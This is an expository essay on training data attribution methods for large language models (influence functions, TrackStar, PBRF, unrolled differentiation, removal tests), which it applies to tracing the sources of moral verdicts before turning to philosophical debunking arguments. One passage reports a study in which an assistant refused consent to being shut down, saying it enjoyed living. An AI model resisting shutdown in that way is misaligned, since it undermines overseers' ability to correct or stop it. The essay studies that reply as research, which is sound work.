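*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* introduced TrackStar, which combines projection with several corrections. For a text $z$, it computes

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)}{\sqrt{V}},$$

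then scales $G(z)$ to unit length and takes the dot product with the query's vector, prepared in the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$, the typical size of each gradient entry, stops a few unusually large entries from dominating. $P$ shortens the gradient to 65,536 numbers. The matrix $R$, which TrackStar estimates from gradients, approximates the curvature.

$R$ mixes gradients from the training documents with gradients from the queries, which reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, such as a shared template. For a set of moral questions, this would usefully downweight the words "Is it wrong to", but it might also downweight morally relevant features that the questions share, such as a general disapproval of lying.

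Scaling gradients to unit length keeps long documents, which tend to have large gradients, from crowding the top of the list. The TrackStar team tested this by taking single training steps on top-ranked passages. On average, a step raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11 percent with the full method, 1.95 percent without $R$, and 0.04 percent without $R$ or the scaling. But a scaled score no longer estimates a leave-one-out effect, because it measures how closely the direction of a document's gradient matches that of the query's, regardless of the size of the document's gradient.

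TrackStar scored all 365 million passages in an 8-billion-parameter model's training data against 5,415 factual queries. The stored gradients took up 87 TB, and the team ran out of memory while accuracy for this model was still improving with more dimensions. Finding the relevant passages is also much harder in so much text. TRAK, an earlier projection method, was fairly good at finding sentences that stated a fact among 300 candidates, but almost never found them among 19.6 million.

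### What influenced a 52-billion-parameter model

The 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues covered four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The queries included simple facts, math problems, code, and replies in which an AI assistant described its own wishes. To save computation, the researchers measured influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a model's parameters, and left out the attention layers.

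Influence was spread unevenly across many documents. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. For the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted had a sequence above 1. They concluded that many documents had contributed to each of these replies. The method can detect copying, since the top 100 sequences for famous quotations all contained nearly identical passages. Apart from such cases, Grosse and colleagues found no clear examples of copying in the assistant's replies.

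In the best-known query, the assistant was asked whether it consented to being shut down. It refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. In the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short strings of words with the query but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America, and another was a news story about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". In the largest model, the top two sequences shared little wording with the query. The first was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew to stay, and the second was about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

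Later papers disagree about whether the study's influential texts were related to the queries by meaning or by surface wording. The study found both, depending mainly on model size. Smaller models' influential texts tended to share words with the query, while larger models' tended to share its themes. But for simple facts, even the smallest model's influential texts often contained the relevant information, and for famous quotations, the largest model's texts matched word for word.

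The best evidence that training text influences a model through its meaning comes from translation. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English sequences that most influenced the shutdown reply and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish versions of the same exchange. The influence was close to zero in the smallest model, but in the largest, according to the talk, it was as strong as on the English original, which shared words can hardly explain.

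The individual examples the researchers printed are weaker evidence. They usually skipped sequences whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant, though they didn't know whether the influence was real or an error. This rule probably removed many sequences that shared wording with the query. Some of the printed examples also ranked only second, third or fourth. Still, crowdworkers who read the top sequences for seven queries found most of them relevant.

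The choice of layers also affected the results. When Grosse and colleagues counted only influence through the middle third of the network, the top texts were usually related to the query by theme. The lower and upper thirds gave texts that shared phrases with the query. Many earlier studies had scored only the last layer to save computation, so they would have tended to find texts with matching wording.

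The influence scores were surprisingly sensitive to word order. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", with only the name treated as the completion, the most influential training sequences consistently mentioned the office before the name. Grosse and colleagues tested this with an invented country. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence on the completion "Zorald Pfaff" than the same fact in the opposite order, and no more than the name alone. In the talk, Grosse pointed to later experiments in which other researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts in one order and found that it did no better than chance when tested in the other. This is some of the best support for the method, because actual training showed the same sensitivity to word order as the scores.

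The same effect could distort a search for the sources of a moral verdict. A typical query describes an act before asking for a verdict, but English speakers often put the verdict first, as in "It's wrong to tell a friend you love a scarf you hate". If the finding carries over, such sentences would get low scores on the query even though they state the verdict outright. The search could easily miss much of the explicit moral teaching in a corpus.

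Grosse and colleagues took the shutdown results as weak evidence that the model was imitating characters in its training text rather than planning for its own survival. A general ability to plan might come from a great many documents, each with too little influence to stand out. The same problem affects moral verdicts. If a model had learned to weigh harms in general, the documents ranked most influential might still be stories about tactful liars, because those most resemble the query.

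They also warn that they studied pretrained models, not the finished assistant. The assistant that wrote the replies had been fine-tuned and was larger than any model they examined. Their results therefore bear on how a model learns to produce such a reply before fine-tuning, not on why the assistant gave that reply instead of another.

### Facts and procedures

A general skill may leave no single document at the top of the list. To detect such skills, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared influence across related questions in their paper *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 math questions that required reasoning, such as finding the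 slope of a line through two points.

For factual questions, the answer was often in the most influential documents. It appeared in the top 500 for 55 percent of the smaller model's questions and 30 percent of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero. The influential documents for reasoning questions often contained what Ruis and colleagues call procedural knowledge, meaning text that shows how to reach an answer, such as a formula, code or a worked example with different numbers. For the larger model, documents that showed how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions.

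A document that influenced one slope question tended to influence other slope questions similarly, even when the numbers differed. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation, and neither did control questions that looked like the math problems but required no reasoning. Some of the correlation seems to come from how the reasoning steps were formatted, but most appears to come from the procedure the questions share.

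Because only a sample of documents was scored, the models may have relied on rare documents that contained the answers but weren't in the sample. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers to some of the reasoning steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that didn't rank in the top 500. It would also be odd for a model to depend on rare documents to subtract small numbers. This second reason is convincing for arithmetic, but it would be less convincing for an unusual moral dilemma that few people have written about.

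Their comparison suggests a test for moral verdicts. A document that states that white lies are harmless is like one that contains the answer to a math problem, while a document that works through who would be hurt by a lie is more like a procedure. If the same documents influenced the verdicts on the scarf, the haircut and the burnt dinner, that would suggest the model had learned something general. It might only be a general tendency to be lenient, though, so this test couldn't establish reason-tracking by itself.

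### Tracing through fine-tuning

Ruis and colleagues took the replies from fine-tuned models, but they took the document gradients and the curvature from the models as they were before fine-tuning. Bao and colleagues developed a multi-stage influence function to connect the two. They treat fine-tuning as a search for parameters that fit the fine-tuning data while staying close to the pretrained parameters $\theta_{\text{pt}}$:

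$$\theta_{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_\theta \left[L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{pt}}\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $L_{\text{ft}}$ is the average loss on the fine-tuning data, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the parameters are tied to their old values. The gradient is zero at the minimum, and differentiating that condition shows how a small change in the pretrained parameters carries over:

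$$d\theta_{\text{ft}} = \alpha\,(H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1}\,d\theta_{\text{pt}}.$$

The original influence function already gives the change that a document $z$ causes in the pretrained parameters, $-H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta_{\text{pt}})$. Combining the two, and dropping the constant $\alpha$ because it doesn't affect the ranking, gives

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) \propto -\nabla_\theta f(\theta_{\text{ft}})^{\top}(H_{\text{ft}} + \alpha I)^{-1}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pt}}(z,\theta_{\text{pt}}).$$

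The new term accounts for how much of a document's effect survives fine-tuning. In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $h$, a change from pretraining keeps a share $\alpha/(h+\alpha)$ of its size. The whole change survives if the loss is flat in that direction, and a tenth survives if $h$ is nine times $\alpha$. On this account, pretraining documents matter most where the fine-tuning data has little effect. A model whose fine-tuning data included nothing about white lies could therefore keep the leaning it learned in pretraining.

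The derivation assumes that fine-tuning moves the parameters only a little. Bao and colleagues checked two pairs of models and found that the distance moved was at most 8 percent of the size of the pretrained parameters. This supports the assumption, but a small move can still change behavior a great deal. In these models, it turned text continuation into instruction following. Preference training has a different kind of loss and needs separate methods.

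On a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters, the new formula was better than the single-stage one at finding sentences that stated a given fact, although the advantage nearly disappeared with heavier damping. Bao and colleagues also asked dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-following model, where fortune cookies originated, and it answered "China". The Wikipedia article ranked most influential said that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and described a similar cookie from Kyoto. Bao and colleagues point out that the article is highly relevant, but they had selected the candidates by their similarity to the query, so the top result was bound to be on a related topic. The article also contradicts the model's answer, and the example doesn't show that the article led the model to give it.

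### Scale in late 2026

Most of these studies scored only a sample of the text on which their models had trained.

| Study | Largest model | Text scored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion parameters | At least 10 million sequences, about 5 billion tokens | Sample |
| Choe and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 billion tokens | Sample of text that the model had probably seen |
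| Ruis and colleagues | 35 billion | 5 million documents, 2.5 billion tokens | Sample |
| *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* | 8 billion | 365 million passages, 160 billion tokens | Whole corpus |

Even 160 billion tokens is small by current standards. OLMo-2-32B-Instruct was pretrained on about 29 times as much text, in 3.1 billion documents. If TrackStar stored a gradient of the same length for each document, the index would be roughly 740 TB. OLMoTrace can search all of that model's training data because it only looks for matching text and needs no gradients.

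Newer methods try to avoid document gradients. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the roles of query and document. They train one copy of the model for ten steps toward a generated text and another for ten steps away from it, then measure how much the two copies' losses differ on each training sample. When they removed the top-ranked samples and retrained from scratch, the loss on the generated text rose more than it did after removing TrackStar's top samples. They ran this check on only four generated texts, and their largest corpus had 230 million tokens. The method also has to go through the whole corpus again for every query. Because its score is an absolute value, it couldn't show whether a document pushed a verdict toward "wrong" or toward "not wrong".

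As of late 2026, a list of top documents usually comes from only a sample of the training data. If researchers score a random 1 percent of documents, they have a 1 percent chance of including the most influential one. A sample works better for estimating the influence of a whole corpus region, such as advice columns, because it contains some documents from every large region. But these estimates can also be unstable. For the shutdown query, Grosse and colleagues fitted a distribution to the highest scores and found that it had an infinite standard deviation, so a few extreme documents could greatly change a region's total.

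## The case that attribution scores do not identify causes

Even if a laboratory could score every document in its corpus for its influence on a model's verdict on white lies, skeptics doubt that the scores would identify the verdict's causes. Large networks violate two of the assumptions behind the influence formula, because training usually stops short of a minimum and the loss doesn't curve upward in every direction. Researchers can still compute a score by using the Gauss-Newton Hessian and damping, but it is unclear what that score measures.

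### What the repaired formula estimates

Early tests were discouraging. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They argued that the estimates' accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the method of approximating the inverse Hessian, and even the choice of test example.

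Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch into five parts. Two are ordinary errors: the formula treats a curve as a straight line, and the computer only approximates the inverse Hessian. In most of their networks these errors were at least ten times smaller than the other three parts, which arise because retraining and the repaired formula have different targets:

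- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a small move away from the finished ones. A network has many minima, so the two can end up in different places.
- Damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- If training stopped early, retraining to convergence without a document combines the effect of removing it with the effect of training for longer.

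Bae and colleagues then wrote down the quantity that the repaired formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Grosse and colleagues later used as their target. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, $y_i(\theta)$ the model's output on training example $i$, and $\ell_i$ the loss as a function of that output. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on a document $z$, the response is

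$$r(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(y_i(\theta),\,y_i(\theta^s)\big) + \epsilon L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is the damping and $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence,

$$D_i(y,y^s) = \ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla \ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s).$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the output stays the same. For the usual losses, minimizing it is equivalent to training the model on its own predictions instead of the original labels. The finished parameters are therefore a minimum by construction, even if training had not converged, so the derivation works. *Steering by Influence* (October 2026) stresses that the repaired formula gives the exact influence for this modified problem, so calling the formula a rough version of the original is misleading.

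The earlier example with four labels on a white lie shows the difference. Three people answered "not wrong" (1), one answered "wrong" (0), and the fully trained estimate was 0.75. Suppose training had stopped at 0.6. If training then continues to the end without the dissenting label, the estimate rises by 0.4, to 1. But 0.15 of that rise would have happened anyway, because the estimate would have reached 0.75 with all four labels. The PBRF rises by 0.2, to 0.8, without damping, and by only 0.12 with damping of 0.5.

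Bae and colleagues tested the idea on five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, deleting 20 random training examples one at a time. The influence estimates correlated at between −0.55 and 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch, but at between 0.81 and 0.99 with the PBRF. Bae and colleagues did not find the strong dependence on depth that Basu, Pope and Feizi had reported. By November 2026, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) described the PBRF as a classical response to the original formula's poor performance.

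This defense is good when influence functions are used to find mislabeled examples, where the effect of further training is only a nuisance. It is weaker when they are used to find where a verdict came from, because the PBRF describes how the finished model would respond to a change in a training example's weight, not how training produced the verdict. An essay that came early in training and sent the model toward one minimum instead of another could have a score near zero.

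### Following the training run

Another reply to the theoretical objection is to drop the assumption of a minimum and follow the training updates themselves. Give a document $z$ the weight $1+\epsilon$ wherever it appears in training, so that $\epsilon=-1$ removes it. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters at step $t$ change with $\epsilon$. For simple gradient descent,

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t-\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_t),$$

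where $\eta_t$ is the step size, $H_t$ is the Hessian for the current batch of $B$ examples, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if the document is in that batch and 0 otherwise.

The last term is the change to the weights from the document itself. The first term carries earlier changes forward, shrinking them where the loss curves steeply. After 500 steps, only 0.7 percent of a change remains in a direction where the step size times the curvature is 0.01, but 95 percent remains where that product is 0.0001. A document's effect therefore depends on when it appeared in training and what came after it, which an ordinary influence function leaves out.

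Researchers call this unrolled differentiation. Computing it exactly requires storing the parameters from every training step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, reduced the storage with a method named SOURCE, which divides the run into segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically stable within each. It therefore needs only a few saved copies of the model (six in their experiments). SOURCE can also handle a model that trained on one dataset and then another. An ordinary influence function computed on the combined data assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both, which is false if fine-tuning has made the model forget some of its pretraining. In tests that included image classification and language modeling, SOURCE predicted the effect of removing groups of examples and retraining better than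 existing methods.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) also follows the training run. Sindlinger and colleagues acknowledge that both methods may match the leave-one-out effect more closely, but left them out of their own tests because they scale poorly to many queries. This is a serious limitation for moral questions. Each verdict takes one query, so tracing how a model judges the scarf, the haircut and the burnt dinner, each in several wordings, takes dozens.

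Unrolling also partly supports the ordinary formula. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) proved in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that if training settles into a local minimum, the unrolled estimate converges to the influence function, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. This holds even if the loss doesn't curve upward everywhere. On a small network that predicted the strength of concrete, the two estimates reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions barely mattered. But the proof requires long training with shrinking steps, so it doesn't cover a language model whose developers stopped early.

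### Noise between training runs

Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would be hard to check. Two runs on identical data produce different models because the initial parameters and batch order are random. Suppose the verdict score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one advice column shifts its average by 0.0005. A researcher would need about 80,000 runs with the column and 80,000 without it for that shift to be twice its standard error.

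The figures above are invented to illustrate a real problem. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check on GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, that removed training examples one at a time. Testing 50 examples took 2,550 training runs. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) treats the average effect of a removal over many runs as the true causal effect, but warns that a stable estimate may take an extremely large number of runs.

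Skeptics cited low correlations with retraining as proof that influence functions fail. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". If chance differences between runs are much larger than the effect of removing one document, even an excellent method's scores will correlate poorly with the results of a single retraining.

They propose a different target, the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. Write $P_D$ for the distribution of the verdict score over models trained on dataset $D$. The distributional influence of a document $z$ is

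$$\Delta\big(P_D,\;P_{D\setminus z}\big),$$

where $\Delta$ is some measure of how two distributions differ. It could be the difference between their averages, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The choice matters. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point changed the average prediction most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. Similarly, without a certain collection of etiquette guides, half of all retrained models might firmly call the white lie wrong and half might firmly call it harmless. If the average score happened to stay the same, a method that looked only at averages would call the guides unimportant.

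*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) has extended distributional methods to large language models. These methods show what models trained on such data tend to do. That is probably what a developer choosing data for the next corpus wants to know, but a user who asks why this model excused the lie doesn't learn how it came to give that answer.

Researchers can deal with noise using fewer retraining runs if they remove many documents at once. In the invented example, if 1,000 advice columns each shifted the score by 0.0005 in the same direction and their effects added up, the total shift would be 0.5, ten times the standard deviation, and researchers could detect it in a handful of runs. The standard test, the linear datamodeling score, also measures the effect of many documents together. Researchers retrain on random subsets of the data, add up each subset's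 attribution scores, and check whether the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the retrained models' outputs.

A good result on this test shows that the total scores are informative, but not that any single document's score is right. Adding scores also ignores interactions between documents, and Bae and colleagues found that the error of this linear approximation rose sharply as they removed more of the training data. Researchers must also choose the groups, so for moral questions they have to decide in advance which kinds of text might matter.

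### Failures on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions mostly fail on these models. They fine-tuned two chat models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Mistral, on mixtures of harmless instructions and 20 harmful examples. They then asked the models for something harmful and checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20. When half the data was harmful, three gradient-based methods were right at least 92 percent of the time for Llama 2. When the share fell to 8 percent, they were right between 0.1 and 7.3 percent of the time, no better than picking at random.

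For a request about insider trading, one method ranked an example about recycling paper highest, and two others ranked an explanation of linear regression highest. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activity on the request and a training example, ranked instructions for identity theft highest. This simpler method was correct about 98 percent of the time for Llama 2 in every mixture.

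Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the definition of influence. They object to the definition because a change in parameters need not change behavior. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the full formula multiplies the change in parameters by the query's gradient, so a change that doesn't affect the query's probability gets a score of zero. However, even a large change in probability can leave the answer the same.

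The result for harmful data is hard to dismiss, because fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the models safe, so the 20 harmful examples must together have caused the unsafe behavior. Other tests in the study are less convincing. In an emotion-classification test, Li and colleagues expected the most influential examples to come from the same class as the query. That expectation favors any method that looks for similar text. They also didn't test EK-FAC, the method behind most of the large-scale results.

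### Removing a property and looking for it

Sindlinger and colleagues published a fairer test in November 2026. They compared a model trained on a full corpus with one trained on the same corpus minus every sentence in which they could find a chosen construction or fact. After confirming which queries only the full-corpus model got right, they checked whether influence scores for that model pointed to the removed sentences.

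The models used two GPT-2 architectures, with roughly 124 million and 350 million parameters, and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers tested GradSim, which compares gradients without correcting for curvature; K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the final eigenvalue correction; and TrackStar, described earlier. For each query, they ranked a sample of about five million sentences by how much more each influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one.

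The table gives results for the largest training runs. For grammar, accuracy is the share of sentence pairs in which the model ranks the correct sentence higher, so guessing would score 50 percent. For facts, the model had to pick the right answer from a list under three phrasings. The last column gives the best result from any of the three methods, counting only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

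| Property | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy after removal | Removed sentences among the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | Up to 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | Up to 30% |
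| Facts, general corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | Up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | Up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions, and TrackStar did best on facts. GradSim was consistently the weakest, which suggests that correcting for curvature is worthwhile.

The facts were surprisingly hard to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and often sentences that mentioned only one. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts they tested, and the filtered model failed on only 261 of these. It may have answered the rest by using hints from related facts or by favoring common answers.

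Among the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest for each Wikipedia fact, 66 percent mentioned only one of the two entities and 19 percent mentioned both. About 22 percent had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influential examples are relevant on average but often lack the property the researcher is looking for.

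A precision of 30 percent doesn't mean that the other 70 percent of the scores are wrong. Removing all the sentences with reflexives showed that they were necessary as a group, but a sentence about a boy hurting his knee may still have more effect than a typical sentence with a reflexive. The removal experiments by Dai and colleagues support this reading, since deleting influential sentences that lacked a construction still lowered accuracy on it. The high score of the Buenos Aires fragment, however, looks like a side effect of the method. A high score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone who found a cookery blog near the top of the list for white lies wouldn't know whether it had contributed indirectly or scored high only because it was short.

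### Keyword search and look-alikes

A search engine may be better than an attribution method at finding documents that state what the model said. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by shared words, was better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving passages that state a given fact. But TrackStar's top passages had more effect on the model's answers than BM25's did, which counts in favor of attribution.

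Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, which recovered the reflexives perfectly, presumably because "himself" is easy to search for. It matched the best influence method on the word order of questions and did worse on everything else.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares attribution methods on practical tasks, tried to remove the advantage of shared words by altering names in the training evidence, for instance replacing Microsoft with Google. Gradient methods then did clearly better than BM25, which relies on matching keywords. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the best gradient method placed 58 percent of the supporting evidence in the top 50, compared with 24 percent for BM25. But no method was best on every task. For choosing useful training data, simple methods that ignore gradients were often as good or better, and they used much less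 computation.

Another result from this benchmark is more worrying for moral questions. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored how well each method ranked them, with 1 being perfect. When they added safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of toxic requests, EK-FAC's score on the same Llama model fell from 0.61 to 0.33. The score for WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognize harmful text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are highly sensitive to style even when the intent is different. A sermon against lying and an essay defending it use much the same vocabulary, so a method with this weakness could list both as support for the same verdict.

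A contrastive query is the natural remedy. The methods in the benchmark looked for data related to the unsafe examples, without subtracting the topic and style those examples shared with a refusal. A contrast should cancel both with little extra computation. It requires a suitable rival answer, which a moral verdict already has. It doesn't reduce noise between runs or close the gap between the PBRF and actual retraining.

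### Disagreement between methods

It would be somewhat reassuring if several methods with different weaknesses identified the same documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, a November 2026 study by Schoenegger and Roth, tested whether they do. It compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks, with 1,000 documents for each combination. The methods belonged to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal activity, separate text-embedding models, and shared words.

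Methods from different families ranked the documents very differently, and this held across models. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, only pairings of word-based and embedding-based methods exceeded 65 percent.

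The disagreement between BM25 and influence functions doesn't count against influence functions, because BM25 is a keyword search and was never meant to estimate the effect of training. Disagreement among gradient methods is more serious. Adding a correction for the Hessian produced rankings with almost no correlation to those without it, although the two versions still predicted each other well in the pairwise test. That result isn't very reassuring, because the test fits a new weight for each query and the weight can be negative, so a method that exactly reversed another's ranking would pass perfectly. For a moral verdict, a reversal would turn every document that supposedly pushed the model toward "wrong" into one that supposedly pushed it toward "not wrong".

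The study doesn't show which method is right, because it compared the rankings with each other and not with the results of retraining. It does imply that anyone making a claim such as "this essay is the source of the verdict" should name the method used and preferably report a removal experiment.

### Why a moral norm is harder to isolate

The best removal experiment so far, by Sindlinger and colleagues, would be difficult to repeat for a norm such as "don't lie to your friends". They say their design works only if a filter can pick out the property in the corpus and the property comes from particular examples rather than from the interaction of many.

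Grammar nearly meets the first condition. English has only a few reflexive pronouns, and a parser can find them. Even so, accuracy on "there are few cars" stayed above 90 percent after the removal, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. Honesty has no such list of words. A novel can convey that lying to a friend is wrong by showing a friendship fall apart, without using the word "lie" or passing judgment. A filter strict enough to catch the novel would also remove much of the text about friendship, tact and betrayal. If the model's verdict then changed, the researcher couldn't tell whether the model had lost the norm or just its understanding of friends.

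The second condition is a bigger problem. A model might work out a judgment on white lies from what it had learned about kindness, trust and harm, even if its training data contained no such judgment. Language models do something similar with grammar. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Misra and Mahowald (2024), who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus and found that models trained on the rest could still handle them, thanks to related constructions. Moral norms overlap at least as much as grammatical constructions do, and many documents of different kinds can support the same norm.

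Experimenters also lack a clear way to tell whether they have removed a moral norm from the training data. A model trained without reflexives should do no better than chance at choosing between "himself" and "herself", so they can check whether that removal worked. Nobody knows how a model trained without the norm against lying should judge a white lie. An even split between "wrong" and "not wrong" might mean that the model had learned no view, or that it had learned both sides of the argument.

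An experimenter could avoid most of these problems by planting an invented norm, such as a rule about greeting strangers on bridges, in a known set of documents. Oba and colleagues (2024) did the equivalent with made-up words, which they inserted into training text, and found that models learned the words' grammar from direct examples but not from indirect ones. A planted norm would allow a fair test of the scores, because the experimenter would know which documents were the right ones. It would also be much easier to trace than the norm against lying, which no one planted and which appears in almost every kind of text.

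## Whether the origin of a moral belief bears on its justification

Suppose a laboratory overcame these difficulties and showed that its model excuses the lie about the scarf because of one batch of preference labels. Should anyone trust the verdict less? Philosophers debated this kind of question long before language models existed. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) finds such arguments in debates about color, mathematics, religion and many other subjects. They start from a claim about what does or doesn't explain our beliefs and end with a negative assessment of those beliefs.

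Most of this literature is about people, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. For a model, the practical question is whether learning where a moral judgment came from should change how much a user trusts it.

### The charge of a genetic fallacy

The simplest answer is that origins are irrelevant. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, illustrates this with a speculation about Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Perhaps the disease led to his views on alienation. Even then, a critic would have to find fault with the reasons Marx gave. Merely pointing to the disease would commit the genetic fallacy, which confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it. Similarly, if there are good reasons to spare the friend's feelings, it doesn't matter whether the model picked them up from an ethics lecture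 or a greeting card.

Ronald Dworkin defended a strong form of this view. According to *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016), he thought that people with good evidence for a belief can just count themselves lucky that their upbringing inclined them toward it.

Kahane agrees that we should judge a claim by the reasons for it, but he thinks origins sometimes matter too. If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, her method has no connection to the truth, and once she realizes this she can't reasonably keep the belief. Kahane calls such processes "off track", though most of them aren't random. His example is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would have admired the opposite just as much. Vavova makes a similar point. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, even though she has learned nothing new about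 Maine.

A cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps cause the belief and is also his evidence for it.

Someone can have good reasons for a belief even though those reasons played no part in producing it. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri imagines a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent grounds for thinking the defendant guilty, but who ignores them and believes he is guilty because a coin came up heads. A language model may be in a similar position when it defends the white lie, since its stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The verdict's origin hardly matters to a user who finds the defense convincing, since they can rely on the defense itself, but it does matter to a user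 who takes the verdict on trust, because they are relying on whatever produced it.

Kahane observes that moral arguments eventually run out of reasons, and people then appeal to intuitions, such as the feeling that a kind word about a scarf wrongs nobody. An intuition's origin matters more than an argument's, because if someone debunks the intuition, the belief may have no other support.

### How an origin could debunk a belief

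Kahane reduces debunking arguments to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal premise: some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. Epistemic premise: that process is off track.
3. Therefore, the person's belief is unjustified.

The causal premise requires that an off-track process explain the belief in a way that leaves no role for anything that does track the truth. Finding a cause unrelated to the belief's truth is not enough, because every belief has some causes like that. Kahane suggests that if Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this is no reason to doubt relativity. Kahane also separates how a belief began from what sustains it. Marx's illness might have prompted him to look for good reasons, and those reasons might then have kept him convinced.

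Even a successful debunking argument doesn't show that a belief is false or that the opposite belief is justified, and both sides of a dispute may have debunking explanations. For example, someone who debunked the verdict "not wrong" would still need a separate argument for "wrong".

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, applies this kind of reasoning to all human values at once. Her target is realism about value, the view that some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

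1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of our evaluative judgments.
2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent truths about value or that it has some relation.
3. If there is no relation, most of our evaluative judgments are probably off track, barring an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If there is a relation, the natural account is that selection favored ancestors who could grasp these truths, but there is a better scientific explanation.
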